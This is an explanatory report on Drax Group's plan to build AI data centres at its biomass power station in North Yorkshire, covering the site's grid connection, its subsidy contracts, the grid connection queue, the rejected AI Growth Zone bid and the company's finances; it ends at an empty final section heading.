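# Drax Group's plan for AI data centres at its North Yorkshire power station

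## Drax Power Station and how its electricity is sold

Drax Group, the listed owner of Britain's largest power station, plans to host artificial intelligence (AI) data centres on the plant's land near Selby in North Yorkshire. On 3 November 2026 it announced an agreement with Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, and Radiant, Brookfield's AI infrastructure business, to develop more than 1 gigawatt (GW) of capacity there in stages, beginning with up to 100 megawatts (MW) from early 2028. *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain's largest power station* (Stan, 2026) reported that the first 100 MW still needs planning permission, regulatory and grid approvals, a tenant, and a final investment decision (the formal commitment of money) from each partner.

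### From coal to wood pellets

Much of what Drax can offer a data centre company dates from the site's years as a coal plant. The power station stands by the River Ouse, between Selby and Goole, and is named after a nearby village. The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board built it in two halves, the first running by 1974 and the second by 1986. Each half had three 660 MW generating units, each with its own boiler, turbine and generator. The six units had a total capacity of 3,960 MW, more than any other power station in the country. The plant had several owners after privatisation in 1990. One of them, the American company AES, gave it up in 2003 under £1.3 billion of debt, and Drax floated on the London Stock Exchange in 2005.

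By 2010 the power station was burning some biomass (plant matter used as fuel) along with coal. The full conversion began in 2012, according to Drax's *Government support for low-carbon dispatchable generation from 2027*. Three units were running entirely on compressed wood pellets by 2016, and a fourth followed in 2018. Drax planned to rebuild the other two to burn gas but never did, and it closed them in 2021, ending the site's use of coal. The pellets arrive by rail, many of them from Drax's own plants in the United States and Canada. In 2025 its pellet business produced 4.2 million tonnes and shipped 3.1 million tonnes to the power station.

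This history explains the two capacity figures that appear in most descriptions of the site. The four converted units can generate 2.6 GW, but the site has about 4 GW of grid access, which is the right to send power to the transmission network (the high-voltage lines that carry electricity across the country) or take power from it, up to a stated limit. The connection is still the size of the original six-unit plant. The two closed units, at 660 MW each, account for about 1.3 GW, which is the figure Drax's annual report for 2025 gives for the grid access it has beyond its working generators. Adding this to the 2.6 GW gives 3.9 GW, which the company rounds to 4 GW.

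The estate covers more than 1,000 acres and is close to the national fibre-optic network. It also has cooling systems, which data centres need because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Drax is also looking at using power from the grid to keep the idle turbines spinning, because their weight would help to hold the electricity system steady.

### Power, energy and the meter

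Megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer uses it. One gigawatt is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, and a convenient unit for a whole power station is the terawatt-hour (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW plant that never stopped would produce 8.76 TWh a year. A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW would use a tenth of that, or about 0.9 TWh.

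The four biomass units could produce almost 23 TWh a year if they ran at full capacity all year. In 2025 they produced 15.0 TWh, about two-thirds of that maximum and a record for biomass at the site. In 2023 they produced 11.5 TWh, or half the maximum. A 1 GW data centre running round the clock would use more than half of the 2025 output.

Drax says the power station generated just over 5% of the UK's electricity between October 2024 and September 2025. It generated about 10% of the country's renewable electricity. UK rules class the wood it burns as renewable, which critics dispute. At times of peak demand, it supplied an average of 19% of renewable power, and more than half on some days. Its share is higher at those times because it is dispatchable, meaning its operators can raise or lower its output on request.

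A biomass unit running at half load can soon reach full load if demand jumps on a still January evening, when solar panels produce nothing and wind farms produce little. The engineers who designed the original coal units wanted each to be able to change its output by 5% of full power a minute, which would take a 660 MW unit from 330 MW to full power in ten minutes. Drax points to a recent winter in which cold, windless weather led the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, to issue three notices warning of tight supply. Drax has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the government took advice from NESO on the same question and also concluded that it wanted the plant to stay open.

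The drawback of a dispatchable plant is that its operator has to buy fuel, which a wind farm doesn't need. A unit that burns pellets is worth running only when the price of electricity, plus any subsidy, covers the cost of the pellets.

A data centre built beside a power station could buy its electricity in two ways. With front-of-the-meter supply, the electricity reaches the data centre through the public grid. With behind-the-meter supply, the generator feeds the data centre directly without using the public grid, as solar panels do when they power the house they are installed on.

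Drax's annual report describes a first data centre of about 100 MW that would import power from the grid, using transformers that once served the coal units. It would stand on the power station's land but be an ordinary grid customer, and it could keep running if every biomass unit stopped. The larger capacity that Drax wants later could take power directly from the generators under a long-term contract. If a data centre took 500 MW this way while all four units ran at full power, 2.1 GW would remain for the grid.

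### The subsidies the power station receives now

The power station sells its electricity on the market and also receives subsidies, which consumers pay for through their bills. Unit 1 has a contract for difference (CfD), while units 2, 3 and 4 come under an older scheme, the Renewables Obligation.

A CfD guarantees a generator an agreed "strike price" for each megawatt-hour (MWh). The Subsidy Advice Unit's *Referral of the proposed subsidy to Drax Power Limited* (2025) includes the government's account of how it works. The generator sells its electricity at the market price. It receives the difference when a reference price, which stands for the market price, is below the strike price, and pays the difference back when the reference price is above it. The government-owned Low Carbon Contracts Company (LCCC) signs the contracts and handles the payments.

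In round, invented numbers, take a strike price of £100 per MWh and a generator that produces 1,000 MWh:

- **The reference price is £70.** The generator sells its electricity for £70,000 and the LCCC pays it another £30,000.
- **The reference price is £120.** The generator sells its electricity for £120,000 and pays £20,000 back to the LCCC.

Either way it ends up with £100,000.

In practice, the generator does not always sell at exactly the reference price. Argus Media reported that unit 1's reference price comes from season-ahead prices, at which traders buy and sell electricity for delivery over the coming summer or winter. The reference price then holds for six months, so in the first example the top-up stays at £30 per MWh all season, whatever happens on a particular day. If the generator runs on an evening when power sells for £90 per MWh, it collects £120 in total. If it runs through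 a windy night when power sells for £40, it collects £70, which may not cover the cost of the pellets. The contract protects the generator from a long spell of low prices, but still gives it a reason to run when electricity is scarce and to stop when it is plentiful.

Under the Renewables Obligation, generators earn certificates for the renewable electricity they produce and sell them to electricity suppliers, who must hold a certain number. Generators receive this money on top of the market price for their electricity, and they don't have to pay any of it back when prices are high.

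Ember's *£1bn but falling* (2026) puts the power station's payments from the Renewables Obligation and the CfD at £999 million in 2025, the most it has ever received in a year. Ember is an energy think tank and a critic of these payments, but it took the Renewables Obligation figure, £728 million, directly from Drax's accounts. The other £271 million is Ember's estimate of the CfD payments, based on the LCCC's daily data. Units 2, 3 and 4 generated 10.4 TWh that year, so the Renewables Obligation was worth about £70 per MWh. The remaining 4.6 TWh or so came from unit 1, which puts the CfD top-up at roughly £59 per MWh. Drax has received £8.72 billion from the two schemes since 2012.

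Both existing support schemes for the power station end in March 2027. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, gave 2027 as the closing year for both in *The government's support for biomass*. Jeremy Pocklington, the senior civil servant at the energy department, told a parliamentary committee by letter that the replacement starts on 1 April 2027, the day after the existing support stops. The replacement is a contract for difference (CfD) that covers all four units until March 2031, but it applies to only about 6 TWh a year, well under half of what the power station generated in 2025. The government had concluded that large biomass plants would not have enough incentive to keep operating after 2027 without support. From April 2027, Drax will therefore own a good deal of generating capacity for which it has no subsidised use, as well as a grid connection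 that is already larger than its generators need.

### The queue for a grid connection

The connection may be the more valuable of the two. A large data centre in Britain needs the right to take power from the grid, and the queue for that right has grown very fast. Ofgem (2025), the energy regulator for Great Britain, published figures on the queue from the network companies' trade association. They cover demand connections, which are for customers that use electricity.

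| Contracted demand offers | November 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission network | 17 GW | 97 GW |
| Local distribution networks | 24 GW | 29 GW |
| Total | 41 GW | 125 GW |

(The June figures add up to 126 because of rounding.) Almost all of the growth was on the transmission network, where the biggest users connect, as does the power station itself.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Data centres face hefty fees to secure connections* gives Great Britain's peak demand in 2025 as 45 GW. Computer Weekly gives the same figure for 11 February 2026, and the government puts the winter peak in 2025 at 51.5 GW. On any of these figures, the customers waiting in June 2025 had asked for well over twice the country's peak demand.

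Data centres accounted for about 73 GW of the 125 GW. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) used Ofgem's July 2026 consultation document to identify around 315 data centre projects in the count. Forty were for 500 MW or more each, and together they made up 43% of the capacity. Only about 2 GW of data centres were already connected. If Drax and its partners built everything they are considering, the data centres at that site would equal at least half of the capacity already connected.

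*Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Ofgem's updated count, on 7 December 2026, put the data centre queue at 75.8 GW across 373 projects. Campbell works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the data centre boom, but the figures are Ofgem's. Perhaps the most telling is the 8.2 GW due to connect by 2030, about a ninth of the queue. The rest has either a later date or none that Ofgem could identify.

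The queue for grid connections is an unreliable guide to what developers will build. Places have traditionally gone to whoever applied first, and the waits are long, so developers apply early and at more sites than they need. A company that wants one 500 MW data centre can apply at five sites, adding 2.5 GW to the queue. Ofgem's *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026) says that many of the projects are unlikely to progress and that they hold up the ones that could. The regulator has proposed charges for keeping a place in the queue, which could run to millions of pounds for a data centre. The government intends to publish a list of strategically important projects that will go to the front. The list would include AI Growth Zones, areas the government selects for faster planning and grid access.

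An existing grid connection is valuable because a new applicant has to wait while the applications ahead of it, including speculative ones, are dealt with. Drax's *Building the energy system behind Britain's next industrial era* mentions delays of up to 15 years for some data centre projects, though that is the extreme case and Drax has a connection to sell. Ofgem says that its wider reforms have brought forward around 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years, which implies that those projects had faced long waits. A developer that could use capacity already in place at the power station might avoid much of that delay and some of the cost of new lines and substations.

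It is less clear how much of the 4 GW a data centre could use. The Generating Board built the connection to carry electricity out of the site, and a front-of-the-meter data centre would need to bring electricity in. The transformers exist, but Drax's *Enabling the UK's digital future* acknowledges that the first 100 MW still depends on approvals from the government and the network bodies.

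## February to November 2025: a new subsidy contract and the first data centre proposals

Drax was already talking to data centre companies when it agreed a new subsidy for the power station in 2025. Reports that it wanted a "carbon-negative" data centre on the site first appeared in November 2024, according to ServerNews' *Великобритания отклонило заявку на создание 1,2-ГВт «углеродно-отрицательного» ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of coverage by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. By February 2025 Drax was discussing power sales with data centre operators, and it said they liked the idea of building next to a biomass plant.

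On 10 February 2025 Drax and the government agreed heads of terms, a non-binding outline of the contract that would replace the power station's existing subsidies. In Drax's *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD agreement* (2025), chief executive Will Gardiner said the deal would create options for investment in "large-scale carbon removals and data centres". The announcement gave no size, cost or date for a data centre.

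### The deal reached in February

The outline set a strike price of £113 per MWh in 2012 prices for the four-year CfD, which starts in April 2027. The contract limits subsidised output to about 6 TWh a year, a limit Drax calls the generation collar.

The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement by the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2025) gave the government's reasons for the new contract. The government could have replaced the power station with new gas plants, but it saw significant risks in relying on them being ready by 2027. Its central projections also showed that keeping the power station, but using it much less than before, would be the cheapest option for bill payers. Ministers said the old arrangements had let Drax make "unacceptably large profits". They expected the new deal to halve the subsidy, saving nearly £6 per household per year, and they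 added stricter rules on where the wood comes from.

They also said that burning biomass without capturing the carbon dioxide "is not a long-term solution", and promised to have proper alternatives ready in four years. The deal therefore secured the power station's income until March 2031 but not beyond, while a data centre is a much longer commitment.

### From outline to contract

The strike price could still change before signing, because Drax buys much of its fuel in dollars. Pocklington sent Parliament a summary of the terms that assumed 80% of the fuel cost would come from the United States. The strike price would fall, with no limit on how far, if the pound strengthened against the dollar before signing, but could rise only slightly if the pound weakened.

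By the end of July, Parliament had passed the necessary legislation and the competition authority had finished reviewing the subsidy. DirectorsTalk's *Drax Group delivers stable H1 results and higher dividend* (2025) carried the company's half-year results, in which Drax now gave the data centre a potential size of more than 1 GW. Drax was also taking part in an application to make the area an AI Growth Zone.

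The same results show roughly how much income Drax stood to lose. Its biomass generation business made £332 million in six months by the company's main profit measure, adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, excluding certain items). From April 2027, Drax aims to average £100–200 million a year from the power station, before any extra profit on unsubsidised electricity.

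Drax signed the contract with the LCCC on 5 November 2025. The strike price was £109.90 per MWh in 2012 prices, about 3% less than in February. According to Drax's *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD contract agreement* (2025), changes in exchange rates had reduced the expected cost of biomass enough to leave the earnings forecast unchanged. The other terms were substantially the same.

### How the contract pays the power station

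The contract sets the strike price in 2012 prices and raises it each year with consumer price inflation. Pocklington's summary gives the original £113 as £155 in 2023–24 prices, which makes £109.90 about £151. If inflation has averaged 3% a year since then, the strike price would be around £165 in late 2026. The calculations below use 2023–24 prices because the government's estimates do.

The LCCC will calculate the top-up from a season-ahead reference price, as it does now for unit 1. *Drax Analysis* (Shanks, 2025) gives the energy minister's estimate of the cost as about £470 million a year at the February strike price. Over 6 TWh, that is a top-up of about £78 per MWh, so the government must have expected a reference price of about £77. At the lower strike price of £151 that Drax eventually signed for, the top-up would be about £74 and the yearly cost about £445 million. If the reference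 price rose above £151, Drax would have to pay back the difference.

The limit on subsidised output is higher in winter, when the country needs the power station most. The heads of terms set the limit as a load factor, the share of a plant's maximum possible output that it produces. The contract also requires a minimum output in each season.

| Season | Minimum load factor | Subsidy stops above | Subsidised output at the limit |
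|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 11% | 16% | about 1.8 TWh |
| Winter | 33% | 38% | about 4.3 TWh |

If the power station produces less than the minimum, Drax pays 35% of the reference price for every missing megawatt-hour. At a reference price of £77, a winter shortfall of 100,000 MWh would cost it about £2.7 million. Drax also has to show every winter that each of the four units can still reach its expected capacity of about 645 MW. It can't close one or two units and produce the whole 6 TWh from the others. Slaughter and May (2025), the law firm that advised Drax, confirms that the signed contract includes minimum outputs for individual units as well as the whole station.

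Once the power station reaches the limit for a season, it can keep generating and sell the electricity at market prices without the top-up. This is called merchant generation, and the contract places no limit on it. If the market price on a winter evening is £120 per MWh, Drax receives £120 from the buyer and £74 from the LCCC for each MWh below the limit, or £194 in total. Above the limit, it receives only the £120 and has to pay for the pellets out of that.

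The government said in February that Drax "won't generate" when renewable power is abundant, but the terms only stop the subsidy at those times. Argus Media's *Utility Drax outlook strong to 2031 on deal with UK gov* (2025) noted on the day of the announcement that Drax's interest in data centres and carbon capture suggested it might generate more electricity than the subsidy covers.

An analysis that Drax commissioned assumed that all four units would close in 2027 without a subsidy, because their costs would exceed their income. Ordinary market sales are therefore unlikely to keep them running for most of the year, although the units might still make a profit when electricity prices are highest. A long contract with a data centre, at a high enough price, could make it worthwhile to run them for more of the year.

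Soon after the signing, Gardiner (2025) argued in a newspaper column, *New deal with the Government provides the foundations for Drax Power Station*, that once Drax had met its obligations to the government, it could generate power for a data centre and have the data centre's users pay for it. The power station would then depend less on household bills.

### The gain share

Drax must share its profits with the LCCC if they exceed an average of £160 million a year. Profits are calculated as the power station's revenue minus allowable operating costs and capital investment. Drax pays the LCCC 30% of any profits between £160 million and £210 million, and 60% of anything above £210 million.

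Pocklington's summary includes two examples. With average returns of £200 million, £40 million falls in the 30% band and Drax pays £12 million. With £300 million:

- **From £160 million to £210 million:** 30% of £50 million is £15 million.
- **Above £210 million:** 60% of £90 million is £54 million.

Drax pays £69 million in total and keeps £231 million. These are yearly averages, so over the four years it would pay £276 million.

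The averaging helps Drax if its profits are uneven. For example, if its returns over four years were £100 million, £100 million, £200 million and £440 million, the average would be £210 million and Drax would owe £15 million a year, or £60 million altogether. If the LCCC assessed each year separately, Drax would owe £12 million for the third year and £153 million for the fourth. Drax could therefore pay much less than the 60% rate on a year of very high electricity prices, provided the other years were poor.

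The definition in the heads of terms refers to all of the power station's revenue, not just the subsidised part, so profits from merchant generation would seem to count, including any from selling electricity to a data centre before April 2031. If the average was already above £210 million, Drax would keep only 40p of each extra pound.

### The capacity left over

The subsidised 6 TWh is 26% of the 22.8 TWh that the four biomass units could produce in a year at their full 2.6 GW. The government's figure is 27%, because it counts the units at 645 MW each and the limit is slightly over 6 TWh. In theory, the power station could produce nearly 17 TWh more each year without subsidy.

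Gardiner had this in mind when he said, in a statement published by Drax, that the site could supply data centres from "existing and underutilised generation capacity". The biomass units will be underused from April 2027 if Drax cuts output to the subsidised amount, but the description doesn't fit how they run today. Drax (2025) reported that they generated 14.6 TWh in 2024, close to two-thirds of their maximum. They generated slightly more in 2025.

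A data centre drawing a steady 1 GW would use 8.76 TWh a year. Together with the subsidised 6 TWh, that makes 14.8 TWh, almost exactly what the power station produced in 2025. The government had said it wanted the power station to play "a much more limited role", but if the biomass units supplied a data centre of the size Drax was describing, they would run about as much as they do now, and the data centre would buy nearly 60% of the output.

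Nearly 17 TWh is also more than Drax could sell in practice. Each unit has to stop for maintenance, and the contract requires Drax to produce at least 3.7 TWh every winter before any output counts as being for a data centre.

### Baringa's estimate of the saving

Drax said the contract would save consumers money, based on a study it had commissioned from the consultancy Baringa. *Value for money assessment of the low-carbon dispatchable CfD* (2025) estimated the saving at £1.6–3.1 billion over the four years, in 2023 prices. It compared the contract with a scenario in which the power station closes after March 2027 and the country pays for other plants to replace it.

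Baringa's central case breaks down as follows:

| Effect over four years | £ million |
|---|---|
| Lower wholesale electricity prices | +1,814 |
| Top-ups to Drax | −1,847 |
| Higher top-ups to other generators | −393 |
| Lower capacity payments | +2,694 |
| **Net saving** | **+2,268** |

The third row is there because other generators also have CfDs. When the power station runs, it lowers the market price, so the LCCC has to pay those generators a larger difference.

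Without the capacity payments, the contract would cost consumers £426 million more than it saved. These payments come from the Capacity Market, in which the government uses auctions to pay plants to be available when supply is short. All winning plants receive the same price. If the power station has its own contract, the government can buy less capacity in the auction, and the price falls for everyone. Baringa's range is so wide because the size of the fall depends on other companies' bids, which are hard to predict.

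Some of Baringa's choices probably make the saving look larger. It took 2.64 GW out of the auctions, the combined contribution of the power station and Lynemouth, a smaller biomass plant in Northumberland. The government took out 2.2 GW for Drax alone. In its scenario without Drax, Baringa also counted the cost to consumers of replacement plants but left those plants out of its wholesale price calculation, even though any electricity they generated would lower prices. Baringa acknowledged that this might overstate the benefit but expected the effect to be small, because most of the replacements would probably be gas plants that run only at peak times or refurbished older ones.

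Shanks put the saving much lower, at £170 million a year, or about £0.7 billion over the contract. The government estimated that it would save £640 million a year in the Capacity Market and spend £470 million a year on the top-ups. Its estimate differs from Baringa's central figure mostly because it left out any effect on wholesale prices.

In both studies, the contract is cheaper than closing the power station and paying for new capacity, which is reasonable evidence for the government's decision. The larger figures deserve more caution. When Drax signed the contract in November, Gardiner called Baringa's analysis independent and quoted only the top of the range, "up to £3.1 billion". Both estimates date from February, before the strike price fell, and the lower price should add about £100 million to the saving over four years. Baringa modelled the power station running up to the subsidised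 limit, so its estimate excludes any extra generation that a data centre might pay for.

### The AI Growth Zone application

While Drax negotiated the contract, it also sought government help with the data centre. The government announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025 and asked for informal expressions of interest. *Drax Power Station*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025), puts the number of proposals received at more than 200. Formal applications opened in April, and applicants had to meet minimum requirements for power, water, land and planning. *Powering AI Growth*, by the law firm CMS, gives the power requirement as 500 MW by 2030.

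In June, the region's elected mayor, David Skaith, announced that the York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority, which he leads, had applied for an AI Growth Zone with Drax, North Yorkshire Council and the University of York. The area's MP, Keir Mather, supported the application. In *York and North Yorkshire stands ready to deliver pioneering AI Growth Zone*, the authority claimed that the zone could unlock about £85 billion of growth across Yorkshire and the Humber and help to protect up to 7,000 jobs. The £85 billion depended on the region capturing 15% of the UK's growth from AI by 2035, which is a lot to expect from one site.

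The plan was for a 1.2 GW data centre running on electricity from the power station. Green Alliance (2025), an environmental think tank, pointed out that the data centre could take up to half of the plant's generating capacity, and that the plant would burn wood for it in addition to the wood burned for subsidised electricity. At constant full power, the data centre would use 10.5 TWh a year.

Skaith described the region as "shovel ready" and said the zone would create a path to "the world's first carbon-negative data centre". The second claim relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which a plant burns biomass and stores the carbon dioxide underground. UK accounting treats the power station's emissions from wood as zero, so any carbon dioxide it captured would count as a net removal from the atmosphere. The capture equipment, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, would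 have collected at least 8 million tonnes a year, but it had not yet been built. Drax had received planning permission in January 2024, but Gardiner acknowledged in a November 2025 column that BECCS still needed government support and a regional network to transport and store the gas.

Opposition began within weeks. 63 organisations from the UK and from countries that export pellets to Drax asked ministers to reject the application in an open letter of 15 July, Biofuelwatch's *Say no to the UK government funding Drax to power data centres* (2025). Students at the University of York campaigned against their university's part in it. Drax was still promoting the application in November, when Gardiner wrote that the company was proud to take part and was also talking to developers.

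The application failed in 2026. *UK government rejects bid for biomass-powered AI growth zone* (Harrison-Broninski, 2026) reported on 7 October that the news first came from the university, not the government. Sarah Thompson, a pro-vice-chancellor at York, had written to the student campaigners in early August that Drax was "no longer under consideration as a site for the Growth Zone", so the decision must have been made by then. The decision does not seem to have been widely known, because on 20 August Biofuelwatch published another letter, from 106 organisations, asking the new AI minister to reject the application. By October the government had chosen five zones, two of them in England.

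ServerNews reported that the application had not met the selection criteria. The government reportedly found no convincing plan for the power supply, and had concerns about the environment and how much the local economy would gain. The concern about power is surprising for a site next to the country's largest power station. The partners may have been unable to show who would pay to keep the station running for the life of a data centre, because it had no subsidy after March 2031 and no funding for BECCS.

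It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed. The environmental concerns overlap with what the campaigners had been saying for a year, but an application without a convincing power supply might have failed even if nobody had opposed it.

Drax said it had been glad to support the application but had never counted on it alone. The rejection meant Drax would not get the faster planning and grid access that come with Growth Zone status, but it could still build a data centre. By then it was working on the smaller first stage, the 100 MW data centre supplied from the grid.

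## December 2025 to October 2026: the data centre in Drax's business strategy

Drax presented the smaller, grid-supplied data centre to investors on 11 December 2025, five weeks after it signed the subsidy contract. According to Drax's *Trading Update* from that day, the company was preparing a planning application for about 100 MW and hoped to have more than 1 GW after 2031. It might get part of the larger scheme sooner, because the contract lets Drax ask to use up to 500 MW for a data centre while the subsidy is running. The government doesn't have to agree, and would consider the cost to consumers, energy security and sustainability.

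Drax planned to build the data centre with a specialist developer as its partner. "We would effectively provide the land and the power connection and the power," Gardiner said in Reuters' *Drax Plans to Turn Coal-Era Power Station Into Data Centre by 2027* (2025). Drax's share price rose about 2%, according to Bioenergy News' *Drax outlines plan to convert coal-era facilities into data centre by 2027*. The data centre may have had little to do with the rise, because Drax also told investors that day to expect profits near the top of analysts' forecasts.

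On a call with analysts in February 2026, Gardiner split the plan into three phases (transcript in MarketBeat's *Drax Group H2 2025 Earnings Report*, 2026). Phase 1 is the 100 MW supplied from the grid. Phase 2 would add 500 MW before 2031, and Phase 3 at least 600 MW after that. The power station would supply both later phases directly. The total of 1.2 GW matches the AI Growth Zone proposal. Gardiner said he would be "very disappointed" to end up with only the first 100 MW.

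### The £3 billion plan

In the December announcement, Drax also said it expected its existing businesses to produce about £3 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs, maintenance, interest and tax) between 2025 and 2031. More than £1 billion of this would go to shareholders. Up to about £2 billion would go to growth, which could include batteries, other flexible or renewable power, or the power station site.

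About a third of the £3 billion was fairly secure. Drax had collected £0.5 billion of it by the end of 2025, according to its *Full Year Results for the Twelve Months Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). It should receive another £0.5 billion in 2027 because the Renewables Obligation is ending.

That second sum is a one-off that comes from the delay between earning a certificate and selling it. Drax's *2026 Half Year Results* (2026), a set of slides for investors, illustrates this with round numbers. Drax starts 2026 with about 7 million unsold certificates, then earns and sells 10 million during the year, so the stock stays the same. In 2027 it earns only 3 million before the scheme closes but still sells 10 million, which leaves it with none. At about £69 each, selling the 7 million in stock brings in roughly £480 million.

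Subtracting both sums leaves about £2 billion for Drax to find over the six years from 2026 to 2031, or about £330 million a year.

### The income Drax has to replace

The power station made £725 million of adjusted EBITDA in 2025, 77% of the company's £947 million. Drax is aiming for £100–200 million a year under the new contract, which would be a fall of 72% to 86%.

Drax expects its other businesses to make up some of the difference. DirectorsTalk's *Drax Group plc Secures UK Government Energy Contract until March 2031* gives the target Drax set in February 2025: more than £500 million a year from pellets and "FlexGen". FlexGen is Drax's name for its energy services for businesses and its flexible generation, mainly hydroelectric plants in Scotland and new gas turbines. With the power station included, the target for the years after 2027 was £600–700 million.

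This target is more ambitious than it looks. Pellets made £129 million in 2025 and FlexGen £160 million, so together they would have to earn over £200 million more a year. The gas turbines should help, as should repairing a failed grid connection that has shut down half of Drax's largest hydro plant. Drax is also cutting its yearly costs by more than £150 million, which could eliminate over 350 jobs, but the target already includes those savings.

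The power station's profits were already falling before the new contract began. In the first half of 2026 it made £159 million, compared with £332 million a year earlier, according to Drax's *Half Year Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). It generated about 7 TWh of electricity in both periods. Profits fell mostly because Drax received a lower price for its electricity, an average of £85 per MWh across all its plants, down from £116.

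After March 2031 the power station has no contracted income. An HSBC analyst asked Gardiner on the February call whether Drax was discussing that period with the government. He said explicit talks had not started, and that Drax first needed to discuss using part of the station for a data centre. Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer. *UK's Drax first-half profit slides, still expects to meet full-year estimates* (Chourasia) reports that Gardiner's main request to him was to keep conditions steady for investors.

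If the power station closed in 2031, Drax would lose more than the £100–200 million a year it expects to make there, because its pellet plants in the southern United States would lose their main customer. Under the new contract, the station will burn about 2 million tonnes of pellets a year from those plants, which Gardiner said is all they can produce.

The station might still earn something without a contract. Drax's *Trading Update* of September 2026 reported that the company had added a net 0.3 TWh to its sales since late July, during a summer heatwave, at an average of £175.90 per MWh. This was roughly double the average price of its contracted sales for the year, and made the added sales worth about £53 million. But 0.3 TWh is 2% of what the power station generated in 2025, and some of it may have come from the hydro plants, so a few weeks of very high prices would probably not keep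 the biomass units open.

### Carbon capture and pellets

Drax's earlier plan for the power station's long-term future was BECCS. In February 2026, Drax reduced the value of the project in its accounts by £48 million because the political climate and the lack of suitable regulation had made it less likely to go ahead in the short to medium term. The company is keeping the option open but expects to spend little on carbon removal for the foreseeable future. Its July slides list supplying a data centre as a possible use for the site both before and after 2031, but list carbon removal only after 2031.

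Drax had also hoped to sell more wood. The same February results included £337 million of write-downs on pellets, seven times the BECCS figure. About £198 million was for its Canadian business, which sells mainly to Asia under long contracts. Prices in those contracts follow an index, and the cost of wood in Canada has risen faster than that index. Drax had announced in December that it would close one Canadian plant, at Williams Lake in British Columbia. It then began reviewing the rest, which could lead to a sale. Gardiner said, however, that he expected to honour contracts with Japanese and Korean customers that run through the 2030s. The review was still going on in July.

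The other £138 million was for Longview, an unfinished plant in Washington State. Drax had already paused the project. Because the power station was about to burn less wood, the plants in the southern US could supply the share Drax needed to produce itself. Gardiner said the station would need around 3 million tonnes a year under the new contract, with about 1 million coming from other producers. By September Drax had secured nearly all of that outside supply up to March 2031.

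So the data centre became more prominent just as Drax was marking down its other ideas for making money from biomass. But Phases 2 and 3 would also depend on burning wood, so the plan is not a complete change of direction.

### Batteries, gas turbines and solar farms

Drax spent most of 2026 investing in other kinds of power, beginning with batteries, which store electricity when it is cheap so it can be sold when it is expensive. In October 2025 it agreed to buy three battery projects totalling 260 MW from the developer Apatura for £157 million. Early in 2026 it signed tolling agreements for another 450 MW with Fidra and Zenobē. Under these, the owner builds and maintains the battery, while Drax pays a fixed yearly fee, decides when to use it and keeps most of the income. Drax also bought Flexitricity, whose software helps battery owners decide when to buy and sell. Drax's *Trading Update*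 (2026) of 30 April put the battery commitments at about £500 million.

In February Gardiner suggested that roughly £1 billion of the £2 billion growth budget could eventually go into batteries, but he was wary of committing much more before the first ones had earned anything. A Morgan Stanley analyst raised the risk that batteries would compete with each other. Gardiner had just said on the call that Britain would need over 30 GW of them by 2030, up from 7 GW. If companies build that many, the price gap between cheap and expensive hours should narrow, and each battery will earn less. Gardiner thought the electricity market was large enough for this not to be a serious problem.

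Drax also decided to keep three new gas-fired plants of about 300 MW each, which it had considered selling. They are designed to run when demand peaks, and the first, Hirwaun in South Wales, opened in May 2026.

The largest purchase was Bluefield Solar Income Fund, which owned about 0.8 GW of solar farms and 0.1 GW of onshore wind. Drax announced the deal in June and completed it on 31 July. It paid £561 million, and Bluefield had £521 million of net debt, bringing the total value of the deal to £1,082 million. Drax's completion announcement gave the price as £548 million, which seems to leave out a final dividend to Bluefield's shareholders.

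Gardiner had said in February that he was interested in solar and wind because he wanted some steadier income to balance that from batteries and gas turbines, which can vary a lot from year to year because it depends on how much electricity prices move. Bluefield's income is steadier. In the second half of 2025, 57% of its revenue came from government support schemes and renewable certificates, and the rest came from contracts to sell power.

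| Commitment since October 2025 | Value | Capacity | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apatura battery projects | £157 million | 260 MW | late 2027 to 2028 |
| Fidra and Zenobē tolling agreements | about £300 million | 450 MW | 2028 |
| Flexitricity | £36 million | manages about 900 MW for others | already operating |
| Bluefield, including its debt | £1,082 million | about 900 MW | already operating |
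| **Total** | **about £1.6 billion** | | |

By Drax's count, this is about 80% of the £2 billion it had set aside for growth, which leaves roughly £0.4 billion. But the total includes tolling fees that Drax will pay over 10 to 15 years and some Bluefield debt that it took on instead of paying off, so it may have more than £0.4 billion of the cash left. It is not free to spend all of that soon. Drax borrowed £0.8 billion to complete the Bluefield deal and expected its debt to stay above its usual limit, about twice its yearly adjusted EBITDA, until late 2027. It also paused a £450 million share buyback programme after spending only about £75 million.

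None of the £1.6 billion is for the data centre. Drax planned to invest £210–250 million across the company in 2026, and the growth projects it named were batteries, hydro upgrades and gas turbines.

### Whether the profit targets include a data centre

Drax's financial targets do not appear to include income from the data centre. The £600–700 million target for the years after 2027 covered pellets, biomass generation and FlexGen, and left out income from new investments. The forecast of £3 billion in free cash flow also covered only the existing business.

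In July 2026 Drax replaced the profit target with one of £650–800 million in 2029. The new target covered the 0.7 GW of batteries and Flexitricity as well as the three existing businesses, but still left out Bluefield and "other additional opportunities". Drax listed the data centre separately, as an option for further growth. Any profit from it would therefore come on top of this target, and a delay or cancellation would not by itself cause Drax to miss the target.

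The midpoint of the new target is £725 million, £75 million higher than before. Bluefield made about £130 million in its financial year to June 2025. If Bluefield earned the same in 2029, Drax would make around £855 million without selling anything to a data centre, only 10% less than in 2025. This assumes that the pellet and FlexGen businesses grow as planned. Together they made only £141 million in the first half of 2026.

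Drax Group could probably do without a data centre, but it is much harder to see what else would keep the power station open. The batteries and solar farms are on other sites. They could replace the profits Drax loses at Selby, but they would not provide a use for the biomass units after 2031.

### What a data centre would offer

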